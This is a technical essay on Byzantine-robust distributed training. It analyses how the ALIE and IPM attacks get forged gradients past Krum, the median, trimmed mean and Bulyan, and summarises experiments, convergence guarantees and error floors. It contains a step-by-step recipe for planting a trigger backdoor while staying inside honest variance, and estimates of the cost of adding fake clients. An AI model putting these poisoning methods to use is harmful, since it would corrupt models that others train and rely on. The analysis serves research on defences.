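The proof compares the largest possible forged score with the smallest possible honest one. Krum counts h − 2 neighbours. A forged vector has h − 4 copies at distance zero, so only two honest gradients add to its score. Neither can be longer than $2\lVert\bar{v}\rVert$, so each is at most $(2+\varepsilon)\lVert\bar{v}\rVert$ away, and the forged score is at most $2(\varepsilon+2)^2\lVert\bar{v}\rVert^2$. An honest gradient has no neighbour closer than $\varepsilon\lVert\bar{v}\rVert$, so its score is at least $(h-2)\varepsilon^2\lVert\bar{v}\rVert^2$. The forged score is lower whenever h satisfies the third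 assumption.

At ε = 1, the theorem requires more than 20 honest workers, so the smallest case is 21 honest workers and 18 attackers. At ε = 0.5 it requires more than 52 honest workers, and at ε = 0.1 more than 884. Smaller forgeries are easier to get past Krum, and the theorem requires more workers for them only because its proof uses a very low minimum for the distances between honest gradients.

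The other assumptions are restrictive in a large model. If honest gradients are a distance of √S from their mean and √(2S) from each other, the first assumption requires $\lVert\bar{v}\rVert$ to be at least √S, and the second requires $\varepsilon\lVert\bar{v}\rVert$ to be at most √(2S). At ε = 1, the theorem therefore applies only when the mean gradient is between 1 and about 1.4 times as long as the noise. Xie and colleagues accept that the first assumption can't always hold, but consider it reasonable if the variance is not too large. The assumption fails near a solution, where the mean gradient is small.

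Krum is still vulnerable there. The forged vector is $(1+\varepsilon)\lVert\bar{v}\rVert$ from the honest mean, so the earlier formula for z can be applied to it directly. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, which had 14 honest workers and 11 attackers, the forged vector should win when

$$(1+\varepsilon)\lVert\bar{v}\rVert < 3.3\sqrt{S}$$

This covers mean gradients up to three times as long as the noise at ε = 0.1, 1.7 times at ε = 1, and 0.3 times at ε = 10. Xie and colleagues indeed found that Krum failed at ε = 1, with fewer honest workers than their theorem requires, and withstood the attack when ε was large enough.

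### Small vectors for Krum, large ones for the median

Xie and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three attackers each send −0.1. Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then outputs the value with the lowest score. A forged value's nearest neighbours are the two other copies and the honest values 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, for the worker that sent 0. Krum therefore outputs −0.1, and the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

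If the attackers had sent −1, their score would have been about 2.04, and Krum would have chosen the honest value 0.14. The median of all nine values is 0.02 in both cases, because it depends only on the rank of the forged values. Krum adds up squared distances, so the forged vector must be close to honest gradients to be chosen. Even a very small ε stops useful training, because Krum discards all the honest gradients and leaves only a small step in the wrong direction.

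Blanchard and colleagues missed this weakness in an earlier test because they used large vectors. Their vectors also pointed opposite to the gradient, but Xie and colleagues describe that attack as similar to their own with a large ε, which Krum can resist.

### Averaging several vectors

Multi-Krum dilutes the forgery by averaging k vectors. In Blanchard and colleagues' original version, the server selects a vector with Krum, removes it and repeats. Damaskinos and colleagues instead compute the scores once and average the k vectors with the lowest scores. They prove that this version has a form of resilience for any k up to n − m − 2, which is 37 in the example with 51 workers.

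All 12 forged copies have the same score. If that score is the lowest, averaging the k = 12 lowest-scoring gradients includes only forged ones. With k = 37, the average includes 12 forged and 25 honest gradients, so it shifts by 12/37 of z, or 0.32z. At z = 1.36, the largest value at which Krum still selects the forged copies, the shift is 0.44σ, slightly more than the attackers could achieve against the median. A plain average would shift by only 0.32σ under the same attack, because it would include the other 14 honest gradients.

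### Bulyan

Bulyan was a response to another attack on Krum, which makes one very large change instead of many small ones. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault presented both the attack and the defence in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018). In a model with many parameters, an attacker can greatly change one of them without adding much to the total distance.

Suppose all 12 attackers send the honest mean with a single parameter changed. By the scores above, Krum chooses this gradient as long as the change is less than 1.36√S. If a million parameters have the same noise σ, √S is 1,000σ, so the attackers can move one parameter by about 1,360σ. ALIE stays within the same limit but spreads the change evenly over every parameter.

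Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the selected gradient from the pool to a candidate set, until the set holds n − 2m gradients. The server then checks each parameter separately, averaging only the n − 4m candidate values nearest their median.

The rule requires n ≥ 4m + 3, so it allows at most 12 attackers among 51 workers. The server then selects 27 candidates and averages three values per parameter. The median removes a change of 1,360σ in one parameter because most candidates have ordinary values for that parameter.

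When the forgeries are small (z below 1), Bulyan's first stage selects a forged copy in each of its first 12 rounds, even though every round leaves fewer copies in the pool. This raises the attackers' share from 24% of the workers to 12 of the 27 candidates, or 44%. Baruch and colleagues put the figure at up to 48%, twice the original share, but their own description of the algorithm gives 44%. They use this rise to explain why Bulyan suffered more than the trimmed mean in their experiments.

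The second stage then has little effect. If at least two of the 15 honest candidates are above the forged value, the forged value is the median. The three values nearest the median are all forged copies, so the server outputs what the attackers sent. If the honest candidates keep their original spread, this happens for about 99% of parameters at z = 0.36 and about 70% at z = 1.

Repeated selection can admit forgeries that a single run of Krum would reject. At z = 1.5 in the idealised model, Krum selects honest vectors in the first nine rounds. But it counts fewer neighbours as the pool shrinks, so the 11 copies at distance zero make up a larger share of each forged vector's neighbours. In the tenth round a forged vector has the lower score, 55.25S against 56S for an honest one, and by the end seven of the 27 selected vectors are forged.

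## How much damage did the attacks do to trained models?

Baruch and colleagues tested ALIE in 2019 on two image classifiers that were small even for the time. The first classified handwritten digits from MNIST. It had one hidden layer and about 80,000 parameters, and reached 96.1% accuracy without an attack. The second sorted small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. It had seven layers and about a million parameters, and reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Both designs came from the paper that introduced Bulyan.

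The 51 workers in these experiments sent the server their updated parameters instead of their gradients, so the attackers shifted parameters. Over a single training step, this differs from shifting gradients only in sign and scale, because the change in a parameter is minus its gradient multiplied by the step size.

### Shifting every worker at once

Before comparing aggregation rules, Baruch and colleagues measured how large a shift the networks could tolerate. They made all 51 workers add the same z standard deviations to every parameter and used plain averaging on the server, so the average moved by the full zσ at every step.

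| Shift of every worker | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

Random guessing would score about 10% on either dataset. A shift of half a standard deviation (σ) reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than half, but the digit network's by only seven percentage points. Baruch and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the tasks. On easy images, the workers' gradients soon point in similar directions, so σ is small and so is any shift measured in σ.

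These are the best accuracies each network reached during training, because the server saved the best model from each run. The final models may have been worse.

### Four rules on CIFAR-10

In the main comparison, a fifth of the workers (about ten) attacked the CIFAR-10 network with z = 1. Baruch and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under plain averaging. These must be relative drops, since a network that starts at 59.6% can't lose 66 percentage points. The table converts them to accuracies. Its last column is an estimate of how far the attack moved each rule's output, assuming normally distributed noise.

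| Aggregation rule | Reported drop | Implied accuracy | Estimated shift of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 43% | 0.2σ |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% | 0.5σ |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% | 0.8σ |
| Krum | 66% | 20% | 1σ |

The accuracies roughly match those from the first experiment. With Krum, which outputs the forged vector itself, the network scored 20%, close to the 20.9% it scored when every worker was shifted by 1σ. With the trimmed mean it scored 33%, a little better than the 28.4% for a shift of 0.5σ. So the damage seems to depend mainly on how far the aggregation rule lets the update move.

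This also explains why averaging did best. With ten forged vectors among 51, the average moves by only about a fifth of the attackers' shift, whereas the other rules give the forged vectors more weight than their share of the total. On MNIST, where 12 attackers used z = 1.5, the four rules ranked in the same order, and averaging lost little accuracy.

But averaging is no defence, because one worker can move the average anywhere. Baruch and colleagues suggest a hybrid attack for when the attacker doesn't know the server's aggregation rule. One Byzantine worker sends an enormous vector, which wrecks the model if the server averages, and the rest send ALIE vectors. A robust rule would discard the enormous vector, but the ALIE vectors would still bias its result.

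They also varied the number of attackers on CIFAR-10, keeping z at 1. With only 5% of workers attacking, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%, half the drop with 20%. If Krum had selected the forged vector at every step, its output would have been the same as with 20%, and the damage should have been as great. Krum probably selected it only some of the time, because z = 1 is almost at Krum's limit for so few attackers.

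### Planting a backdoor

Baruch and colleagues weren't very interested in stopping a model from learning, because the attacker gains nothing from it and the server soon detects it. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper disagreed, pointing out that a company might want to sabotage a competitor's training run. Most of the paper's remaining experiments concern backdoors, which are harder to notice. A model with a backdoor works normally except on inputs that contain a trigger, for which it gives the answer the attacker chose.

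The backdoor attack uses the same permitted range as ALIE but replaces the uniform shift with a trained one. At each round, the attackers do the following:

1. They estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ for each parameter and fix z, as in ALIE.
2. Starting from the means, they train a copy of the model on images with the trigger, labelled with the answer they want.
3. They clamp each parameter of this copy to between $\mu_j - z\sigma_j$ and $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$.
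4. Every attacker sends the result.

The loss in step 2 has two parts. One is the ordinary classification loss on the trigger images, with weight α. The other, with weight 1 − α, penalises distance from the starting point:

$$\ell_\Delta = \sum_{j} \left( \frac{\text{new}_j - \text{old}_j}{\max(z\sigma_j,\ 10^{-5})} \right)^2$$

A parameter at the edge of its permitted range adds 1 to this sum, one that has moved half as far adds 1/4, and one that has moved twice as far adds 4. The training therefore favours changing parameters on which the honest workers disagree, because the same change adds less to the sum there. The 10⁻⁵ prevents division by a very small number.

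Baruch and colleagues set both z and α to 0.2 and again used 12 attackers among 51 workers. In the first test, the trigger was a single training image that the attackers wanted the model to misclassify. The model gave the attackers' answer more than 95% of the time during training. Accuracy on other images stayed above 95% on MNIST under every rule, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 59.6% to 57.9% under the trimmed mean and to 54.2% under Bulyan.

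The second test used a pattern that can be added to any image, a bright 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner. The attackers wanted the model to classify every image with the square as class 0. Each round, they trained on 1,000 random images with the square added. After training, Baruch and colleagues tested the model on different images.

| Aggregation rule | Normal images, MNIST | Normal images, CIFAR-10 | Trigger succeeds, MNIST | Trigger succeeds, CIFAR-10 |
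|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | – | – |
| Average | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

Averaging again diluted the attack. On CIFAR-10, the trigger did not raise the share of images classified as class 0 above the roughly one-tenth that belong there. Averaging did not protect against more aggressive settings. With z = 1 and α = 0.5 on MNIST, the trigger worked every time, and accuracy on normal images was still 95.6%.

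On MNIST, the server's operator would have had no reason to suspect an attack. On CIFAR-10, models trained with the robust rules lost four to eight points of normal accuracy, which an operator who knew the usual score would notice. Baruch and colleagues argue that an operator training a model for a new task wouldn't know what score to expect.

### Reversing the gradient

Xie and colleagues tested IPM on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They ran 25 workers, each using batches of 50 images, and averaged every result over ten runs. They first trained the model without attacks, for 100 epochs in their main example, so that the attack had to undo progress already made. Then, in each iteration, they replaced randomly selected gradients with forged ones, 12 when the server used the median and 11 when it used Krum.

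The published results are training curves, without a table of accuracies, so it is easier to tell which attacks worked than how much each one reduced accuracy. The median failed at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10. Krum failed at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood the attack at 10.

Training with the median also stopped making progress at ε = 0, when the attackers sent only zeros. Xie and colleagues suggest that small values of ε can increase the variance of training, but counting ranks gives a simpler explanation. With 12 zeros and 13 honest values, the median is exactly zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. If a parameter's true gradient is half as large as its noise, that happens less than 1% of the time, so the server leaves nearly every such parameter unchanged. At ε = 0.1, by the same reasoning, the median equals the forged value for most parameters, and the model slowly moves in the direction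 that increases the loss.

Averaging would have withstood the smallest of these attacks. When 12 of 25 workers send −0.1 times the honest mean, the average still points the right way and has 47% of the honest mean's length. At ε = 10, it would point the wrong way and be more than four times as long as the honest mean. In general, IPM reverses an average when ε is greater than (1 − δ)/δ. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) reports a test on MNIST in which averaging did fail under IPM, with accuracy never rising above chance. The coordinate-wise median exceeded 80%, though in training that also used momentum.

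The median had done well in earlier tests by Yin and colleagues because the attack was weaker. Their Byzantine workers trained honestly on mislabelled digits, with each label changed to nine minus the correct digit. An effective attacker puts all the forged values on one side of the honest ones, but Xie and colleagues think it very likely that the gradients in these tests fell on both sides and partly cancelled.

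### How far the 2019 results carry

The accuracy tests used shifts well above the limit given by the honest-only formula, which is about 0.28σ for ten attackers among 51 workers. This matters more for the trimmed mean than for Krum. It doesn't undermine Krum's CIFAR-10 result, because in the idealised model Krum accepts a forgery from ten attackers with a shift of up to 1.26σ.

If the ten attackers had kept to 0.28σ, they would have moved the trimmed mean by about 0.23σ and Krum's output by 0.28σ. Both shifts are slightly larger than the 0.2σ by which the attack moved the average in the CIFAR-10 test, where accuracy fell by 28%. A strictly hidden attack would therefore probably have reduced this network's accuracy by more than a quarter, but not by half or two thirds. The backdoor tests used z = 0.2, which is within the permitted range, so they need no such correction and are better evidence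 that an attack can succeed while every forged value looks ordinary.

The choice of networks is another weakness. An accuracy of 59.6% on CIFAR-10 is poor, since a standard ResNet-18, an image network from 2015 with about 11 million parameters, can exceed 90%. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues complained that three models on small datasets, all with the same arrangement of workers, were "far away from enough" to validate an attack. Baruch and colleagues also don't report how much results vary across repeated runs. The large gaps between aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 are unlikely to be due to chance, but differences of less than a percentage point in the backdoor tables could be.

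Batch size may matter more than either. Each worker on MNIST used batches of 83 images. Batches of 332 would have halved the noise but required four times as much computation per step. A 1σ attack would then have moved the model only as far as a 0.5σ attack did in the experiment. Based on the first table, accuracy would have fallen to about 89% instead of 82%, if nothing else changed. Accuracy figures for ALIE are therefore hard to interpret without the batch size.

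### Tests on stronger models

Researchers have since used both attacks on larger networks, but mostly to test defences with worker momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its past gradients. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) used worker momentum to train a ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and a language model with 38 million parameters. Their attacks were mild, with a shift of 0.1σ for ALIE and an ε of 0.1 for IPM. High accuracy in such a test is not evidence that the median or Krum would withstand the attacks without momentum.

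The training method can greatly affect accuracy even when the aggregation rule and the attack stay the same. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten honest workers and one or three attackers who used IPM. The server always used the trimmed mean, and the workers sent only some of their gradient's entries to save bandwidth. They used two algorithms that keep different forms of memory of earlier gradients. One reached more than 70% accuracy and the other around 44%.

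*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ALIE on a tiny GPT with 0.4 million parameters, trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Three of the 20 workers attacked with z = 1, and this test also used momentum. The best method ended with a perplexity between 10.6 and 10.7, where lower is better. An untrained model scores above 60, so the model clearly learned something, but without a figure for training with no attack, we can't tell how much damage the attack did.

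Results for rules without memory are scarcer. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) includes runs without momentum, using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, as a comparison for runs with it. *SpectralKrum* (2025) reports that ordinary Krum had a mean accuracy of 26–28% across several attacks when workers held different kinds of data, which was worse than the coordinate-wise median. That agrees with the ranking from 2019, but a mean over several attacks doesn't isolate the effect of ALIE or IPM.

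*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports the most encouraging result, from a much larger model trained in an unusual way. Workers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, and the server combined their results with the trimmed mean. The worst of several attacks, which included IPM, lowered accuracy by about 1% in judging whether film reviews were positive, and by 7–8% in judging whether one sentence follows from another and in sorting questions by topic.

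This does not show that large models resist these attacks. In zero-order training, workers change the parameters slightly in random directions and report how much the loss changes, instead of computing gradients. An attacker therefore has only a few numbers to falsify, rather than one for each parameter. Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained language model, whereas Baruch and colleagues attacked networks trained from scratch.

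### Controlling a fifth of the workers

All of these experiments were simulations in which the researchers ran both the honest workers and the attackers. They gave the attackers a generous share of the workers, 20–24% in the main ALIE tests and 44–48% in the IPM tests. A 24% share is only 12 of 51 machines, but it would be 240,000 phones in a federated system with a million.

*BadSampler* (2024) describes many earlier poisoning attacks as unrealistic for this reason, and also because of the small number of clients and how much the attackers know. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues made a similar criticism in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021). They set out which kinds of attacker a production system could plausibly face, tested attacks on three datasets under those conditions, and questioned how well the attacks work once the server has even a simple defence.

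But the cost of controlling a large share of clients depends on whether the attacker has to break into real devices or can register fake ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) compares the two for a system with about 3,400 clients, whose server limits the length of each update. It puts the cost of taking over a real device at $100 and of adding a fake client at $1. Taking over 170 devices, or 5% of the total, would cost $17,000 and lower the model's accuracy by 3.0 points. Adding 179 fake clients would give the attacker the same share for $179 and lower accuracy by 1.4 points. With 1,458 fake clients, or 30% of the total, accuracy would fall by 17 points.

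Fake clients are therefore a more serious concern in training runs that anyone can join. In a run with 330 nodes, like the one in *Agora*, an attacker would need to add about 17 fake nodes to make up 5% of the total and about 104 to make up 24%. ALIE suits such an attacker because every Byzantine worker sends the same vector. The attacker needs enough real computation to estimate the mean and spread of the honest gradients, but the remaining nodes can send copies.

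## Why does a bound on each step not bound the whole run?

The theorems about the median and Krum limit how far a single combined gradient can lie from the honest mean. A training run adds up thousands of these gradients, so errors that stay within the limit at each step can accumulate into a large one. The attacks can therefore do this damage without contradicting the theorems.

### Krum's original guarantee

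Blanchard and colleagues wanted a rule whose output points, on average, in broadly the same direction as the true gradient g. They call a rule F (α, m)-Byzantine resilient, for some angle α below 90°, if the following holds whatever the m attackers send:

$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\, g\rangle \;\ge\; (1-\sin\alpha)\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \;>\; 0$$

The angled brackets denote the inner product, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the honest workers' random batches. The definition also limits the averages of the second, third and fourth powers of the output's length. Without these limits, a rule could be right on average but occasionally produce an enormous step.

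To show that Krum qualifies, Blanchard and colleagues prove that its average output lies within some distance r of g. The error can cancel at most r of the gradient's length, so the inner product of the average output with g is at least (‖g‖ − r)‖g‖. This has the required form, with sin α = r/‖g‖. If r is half the gradient's length, α is 30° and the inner product is at least half of ‖g‖². If r is greater than the gradient's length, some vectors within that distance point opposite to g, so the proof no longer guarantees a positive inner product.

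For Krum, r is the limit η√S from its proof, where S is the total noise variance, so the guarantee holds only when the gradient is longer than this. Later papers call this the variance-to-norm condition, and *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) lists η for each rule in its experiments. Krum's η is 23.5 with 12 attackers among 51 workers and 58.6 with 11 among 25.

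These numbers are very cautious. With 51 workers and no attackers, the formula still gives about 10, although Krum would then just be choosing one honest gradient. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021) points out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may work where the condition fails. The paper adds that researchers had no other theoretical test for this kind of resilience.

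The convergence theorem for Krum assumes that the condition holds at every point, with the same α. Near a solution the gradient shrinks to zero, so the noise would have to shrink to zero as well. With ordinary batches it doesn't, and Blanchard and colleagues interpret their theorem more modestly, as showing that the model reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most η√S. They call this region "almost flat", which overstates its flatness, because with 12 attackers among 51 workers it includes gradients 23 times as long as the noise.

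### How often is the noise small enough?

Two honest gradients typically differ by √(2S). If the gradient were 23.5 times as long as the noise, that difference would be 6% of the gradient's length. The workers would all send nearly the same vector, so there would be little reason to combine them.

The condition also becomes harder to meet as the gradient shrinks during training. Each time the gradient halves, each worker needs a batch four times as large, so a batch size that meets the condition early in training could fail it later.

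El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, identify this requirement as the main weakness of existing defences. They ran ALIE and IPM against six defences in 736 training configurations, repeating each five times. The attacks often kept the model from fitting even its own training data. These results are evidence about the attacks more than about the requirement, since a run can violate the requirement and still succeed. But they do suggest that ordinary training is noisy enough for attackers to exploit.

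### A guarantee based on spread

Researchers now mostly use a different guarantee, which Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced to cover many rules at once. It leaves out the true gradient and compares the error with the spread of the honest vectors. A rule satisfies it, for some number κ, if for any n vectors and any set H of n − m of them,

$$\lVert F(v_1,\ldots,v_n)-\bar v_H\rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert v_i-\bar v_H\rVert^2$$

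Here $\bar v_H$ is the mean of the vectors in H. The squared error is at most κ times the honest vectors' average squared distance from their mean. The inequality must hold for every possible H because the server has no information about which workers are honest. This property is usually called (b, κ)-robustness, where b is the number of Byzantine workers, which we write as m.

No rule can achieve κ = 0 if there are attackers. Suppose that 12 of 51 workers send 1 and the other 39 send 0. If the 12 are the attackers, the honest workers all sent 0, so the server must output 0. But the attackers could be 12 of the workers that sent 0. The honest mean is then 12/39, or 0.31, and the honest variance is 0.21. An output of 0 has a squared error of 0.095, which is 0.44 times the variance. The same argument for n workers and m attackers gives a minimum κ of m/(n − 2m).

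Allouah and colleagues worked out how κ depends on the number of attackers for each rule. The table gives their expressions without the constant factors, which for some rules are 4 or 6.

| Rule | κ without its constant factor | 1 attacker among 51 | 12 attackers among 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | m/(n − 2m) | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| Trimmed mean | m/(n − 2m) × (1 + m/(n − 2m)) | 0.02 | 0.64 |
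| Krum | 1 + m/(n − 2m) | 1.02 | 1.44 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + m/(n − 2m))² | 1.04 | 2.09 |

The trimmed mean's κ falls towards zero as attackers disappear, but κ for Krum and the median doesn't fall below 1. Krum outputs a single worker's gradient, which differs from the mean even if every worker is honest. The median of skewed data also differs from the mean, even without an attacker.

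### Forgeries within the bounds

ALIE stays well within this guarantee when it attacks the median or the trimmed mean. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, the best possible κ is 0.44, which allows a squared error of 0.44S, or a shift of 0.67σ in every parameter. The attackers can shift the median by at most about 0.39σ and the trimmed mean by about 0.5σ. So even for a rule with the best possible κ, the guarantee permits a larger bias than these attacks produce.

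Krum allows larger shifts, but its guarantee is also looser. In the idealised model, Krum accepts forged vectors up to z = 1.36, where the squared error is 1.85S. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists exact coefficients, and Krum's is never below 6.

IPM shows more clearly that an aggregator's output can be close to the honest mean and still point the wrong way. In the setting with 14 honest workers and 11 attackers, suppose the honest mean gradient is a tenth as long as the noise. The attackers send its exact negative, and Krum selects it. The output then points in exactly the opposite direction from the honest mean but is only 0.2√S away from it, while a typical honest gradient is √S away.

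### Where a step stops making progress

A standard inequality shows when an error in the combined gradient matters. Suppose the loss f is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. A step of size γ against the combined vector F then satisfies

$$f(x-\gamma F) \;\le\; f(x) - \gamma\langle g, F\rangle + \tfrac{L\gamma^2}{2}\lVert F\rVert^2$$

The middle term is the progress the server would make if the loss were a straight slope, and the last term allows for curvature. From here on, let b stand for the bias, so that F = g + b. If γ is no larger than 1/L, the last term is at most (γ/2)‖F‖². After multiplying everything out, the inner products of g and b cancel, leaving

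$$f(x-\gamma F) \;\le\; f(x) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2\right)$$

The step is certain to lower the loss only while the gradient is longer than the bias. Early in training, a bias of 0.4√S may be small next to the gradient, and the attack slows training only slightly. Near a stationary point, the gradient shrinks toward zero but the sampling noise that produces the bias remains, so the bias becomes longer than the gradient.

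IPM against Krum is an exception to this pattern, because its forged vector shrinks along with the gradient. When the server outputs −εg, the bias is −(1 + ε)g, which is longer than g however large the gradient is. No step is therefore safe as long as Krum keeps selecting the forged vector.

Under ALIE, an individual step usually still reduces the loss. The attack adds a positive amount to every parameter's gradient. In a large model, the true gradient has positive and negative entries whose contributions to the inner product with this bias mostly cancel. The bias is therefore nearly perpendicular to the gradient and has little effect on the loss in a single step.

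### Requiring the right direction

Xie and colleagues proposed requiring a nonnegative average inner product with the true gradient. In practice, this is harder to satisfy than the first part of Blanchard and colleagues' definition, even though that part requires a positive inner product of a certain size. The older guarantee for Krum applies only when the noise is small relative to the gradient, while Xie and colleagues want theirs to hold without that condition. They are right that distance alone is the wrong thing to measure.

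Their requirement has gaps as a definition of safety, though. A server that always outputs zero meets the requirement, although its model never learns. The requirement also omits the curvature term, so a rule could meet it and still raise the loss if the server takes large steps.

The more serious gap is that the test ignores movement perpendicular to the gradient. If the true gradient is (1, 0) and the server outputs (1, 5), the inner product is 1 and the rule passes, even though most of the step is error. Where the gradient is zero, the inner product is zero for any output, so every output passes. A test of one step's direction can therefore miss an attack like ALIE for as long as the attack pushes perpendicular to the gradient.

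### Noise cancels and bias adds up

Honest sampling errors partly cancel across steps, because one batch can move a parameter too far up and the next too far down. Their total after t steps therefore grows only in proportion to √t, while the total from a bias that always has the same sign grows in proportion to t. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* calls attacks that coordinate their errors across steps in this way "time-coupled".

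Consider a single parameter on a flat loss, where the true gradient is zero everywhere. There are 20 honest workers, σ is 1, and the step size is 0.1. Attackers add a bias of 0.25 to the combined gradient, which is about what four of them could do to a median. The honest noise in an average of 20 gradients is 1/√20, or 0.22. After t steps, the typical distances are

$$\text{drift} = 0.1 \times 0.25\,t \qquad\qquad \text{noise} = 0.1 \times 0.22\,\sqrt{t}$$

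| Steps | Drift from the bias | Typical movement from honest noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 250 | 2.2 |

After one step the two are nearly equal, so nobody could detect a problem from a single update. After 100 steps the drift is 11 times larger, and after 10,000 it is more than 100 times larger.

Shrinking the step size over time is the usual way to reduce noise in SGD, but it limits the effect of noise much more than the effect of bias. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem uses the standard schedule, in which the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. With steps of 0.1/t, the typical size of the movement from honest noise in this example never exceeds about 0.03. The drift keeps growing slowly and reaches about 0.24 after 10,000 steps. The server could keep the drift bounded by shrinking the steps so fast that their sum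 is finite, but this would also limit how far the model could travel towards a good solution.

Real losses are not flat, and the slope eventually stops the drift. Suppose the loss is ½μx², a bowl with its minimum at zero and curvature μ. The gradient is μx, so each update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma(\mu x_t + b)$$

The parameter stops moving on average when μx = −b, at a distance of b/μ from the minimum. With μ = 0.01 and the same bias, this distance is 25. At a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves about 2.4 units in the first 100 steps, almost as far as on the flat loss, and about 16 units in the first 1,000.

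The step size γ cancels out of the stopping point. If the server cuts γ from 0.1 to 0.01, the parameter takes ten times as many steps to reach the same place. The smaller step size does reduce the effect of honest noise, so the parameter wanders around its stopping point by about 0.16 instead of 0.5. An operator who lowered the step size would therefore see training settle down, just as it would in a successful run.

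The combined gradient does not reveal the attack either. At the stopping point the true gradient is −0.25 and the bias is +0.25, so the server receives zero on average, as it would if training had converged.

The damage depends heavily on the curvature μ. The extra loss at the stopping point is b²/(2μ), which is 3.1 when μ is 0.01 and 0.03 when μ is 1, although the gradient there is the same in both cases. A bias does the most harm in directions where the curvature is low, because the model has to move a long way before the gradient cancels the bias.

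Gaucher and colleagues find the same dependence on curvature with a more general argument. They treat a robust rule as an "inexact oracle", a source of gradients with limited error, and apply existing results about such oracles. In their setting, each worker uses its full dataset, so there is no sampling noise, and the honest vectors differ because the workers hold different data. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least μ in every direction, the gap to the lowest loss has two parts. One shrinks by a constant factor at every step. In the simplest case, the other is at most κG²/μ, where G measures the differences between the workers' true gradients. This bound does not depend on the step size or the number of steps.

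### The error floor in the convergence theorem

For neural networks, whose losses are not bowls, the most complete result is a theorem by Ruan and colleagues. It covers SGD without momentum and any rule that satisfies the κ guarantee. With one convenient choice of its constants, and a step size of at most 1/(8L), the theorem reads

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla f(x_t)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{4\Delta_0}{\gamma T} \;+\; \frac{8\gamma L S}{h} \;+\; 2.5\,\kappa\,(S+G^2)$$

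The left side is the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over all T steps. The loss f is the honest workers' average loss, and h is the number of honest workers.

The first term on the right comes from the starting point. Δ₀ is the gap between the initial loss and the lowest possible loss, and the term shrinks toward zero as the server takes more steps.

The second term is ordinary sampling noise. It falls with more honest workers or smaller steps. But a smaller step size makes the first term larger, so the server has to balance the two. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many steps halve their sum.

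The third term is the error floor. Taking more steps or smaller steps doesn't reduce it. Adding workers reduces it only if the attackers' share falls, because κ depends on that share. If all honest workers draw from the same data, G is zero and the floor is proportional to κS. Ruan and colleagues write σ² for the total noise, called S here, which is why the floor appears in papers as κσ².

This form of the theorem assumes that the differences between workers' data stay below a fixed limit, G. The full version also allows them to grow with the gradient, as G² + B²‖∇f‖². All three terms then increase by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − κB²), and the theorem gives no guarantee if κB² is too large. A server whose workers have very different data therefore needs a more accurate rule to have any guarantee.

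A shorter version of the argument shows where the floor comes from. The descent inequality limits each step's progress to (γ/2)(‖g‖² − ‖b‖²). Adding this up over all steps, and using the fact that the loss can't fall by more than Δ₀ in total, gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert g_t\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\Delta_0}{\gamma T} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert b_t\rVert^2$$

The κ guarantee limits ‖b‖² at each step to about κS. It doesn't require the biases at different steps to cancel, so the average on the right need not shrink. A proof that uses only a per-step bound can't remove this term.

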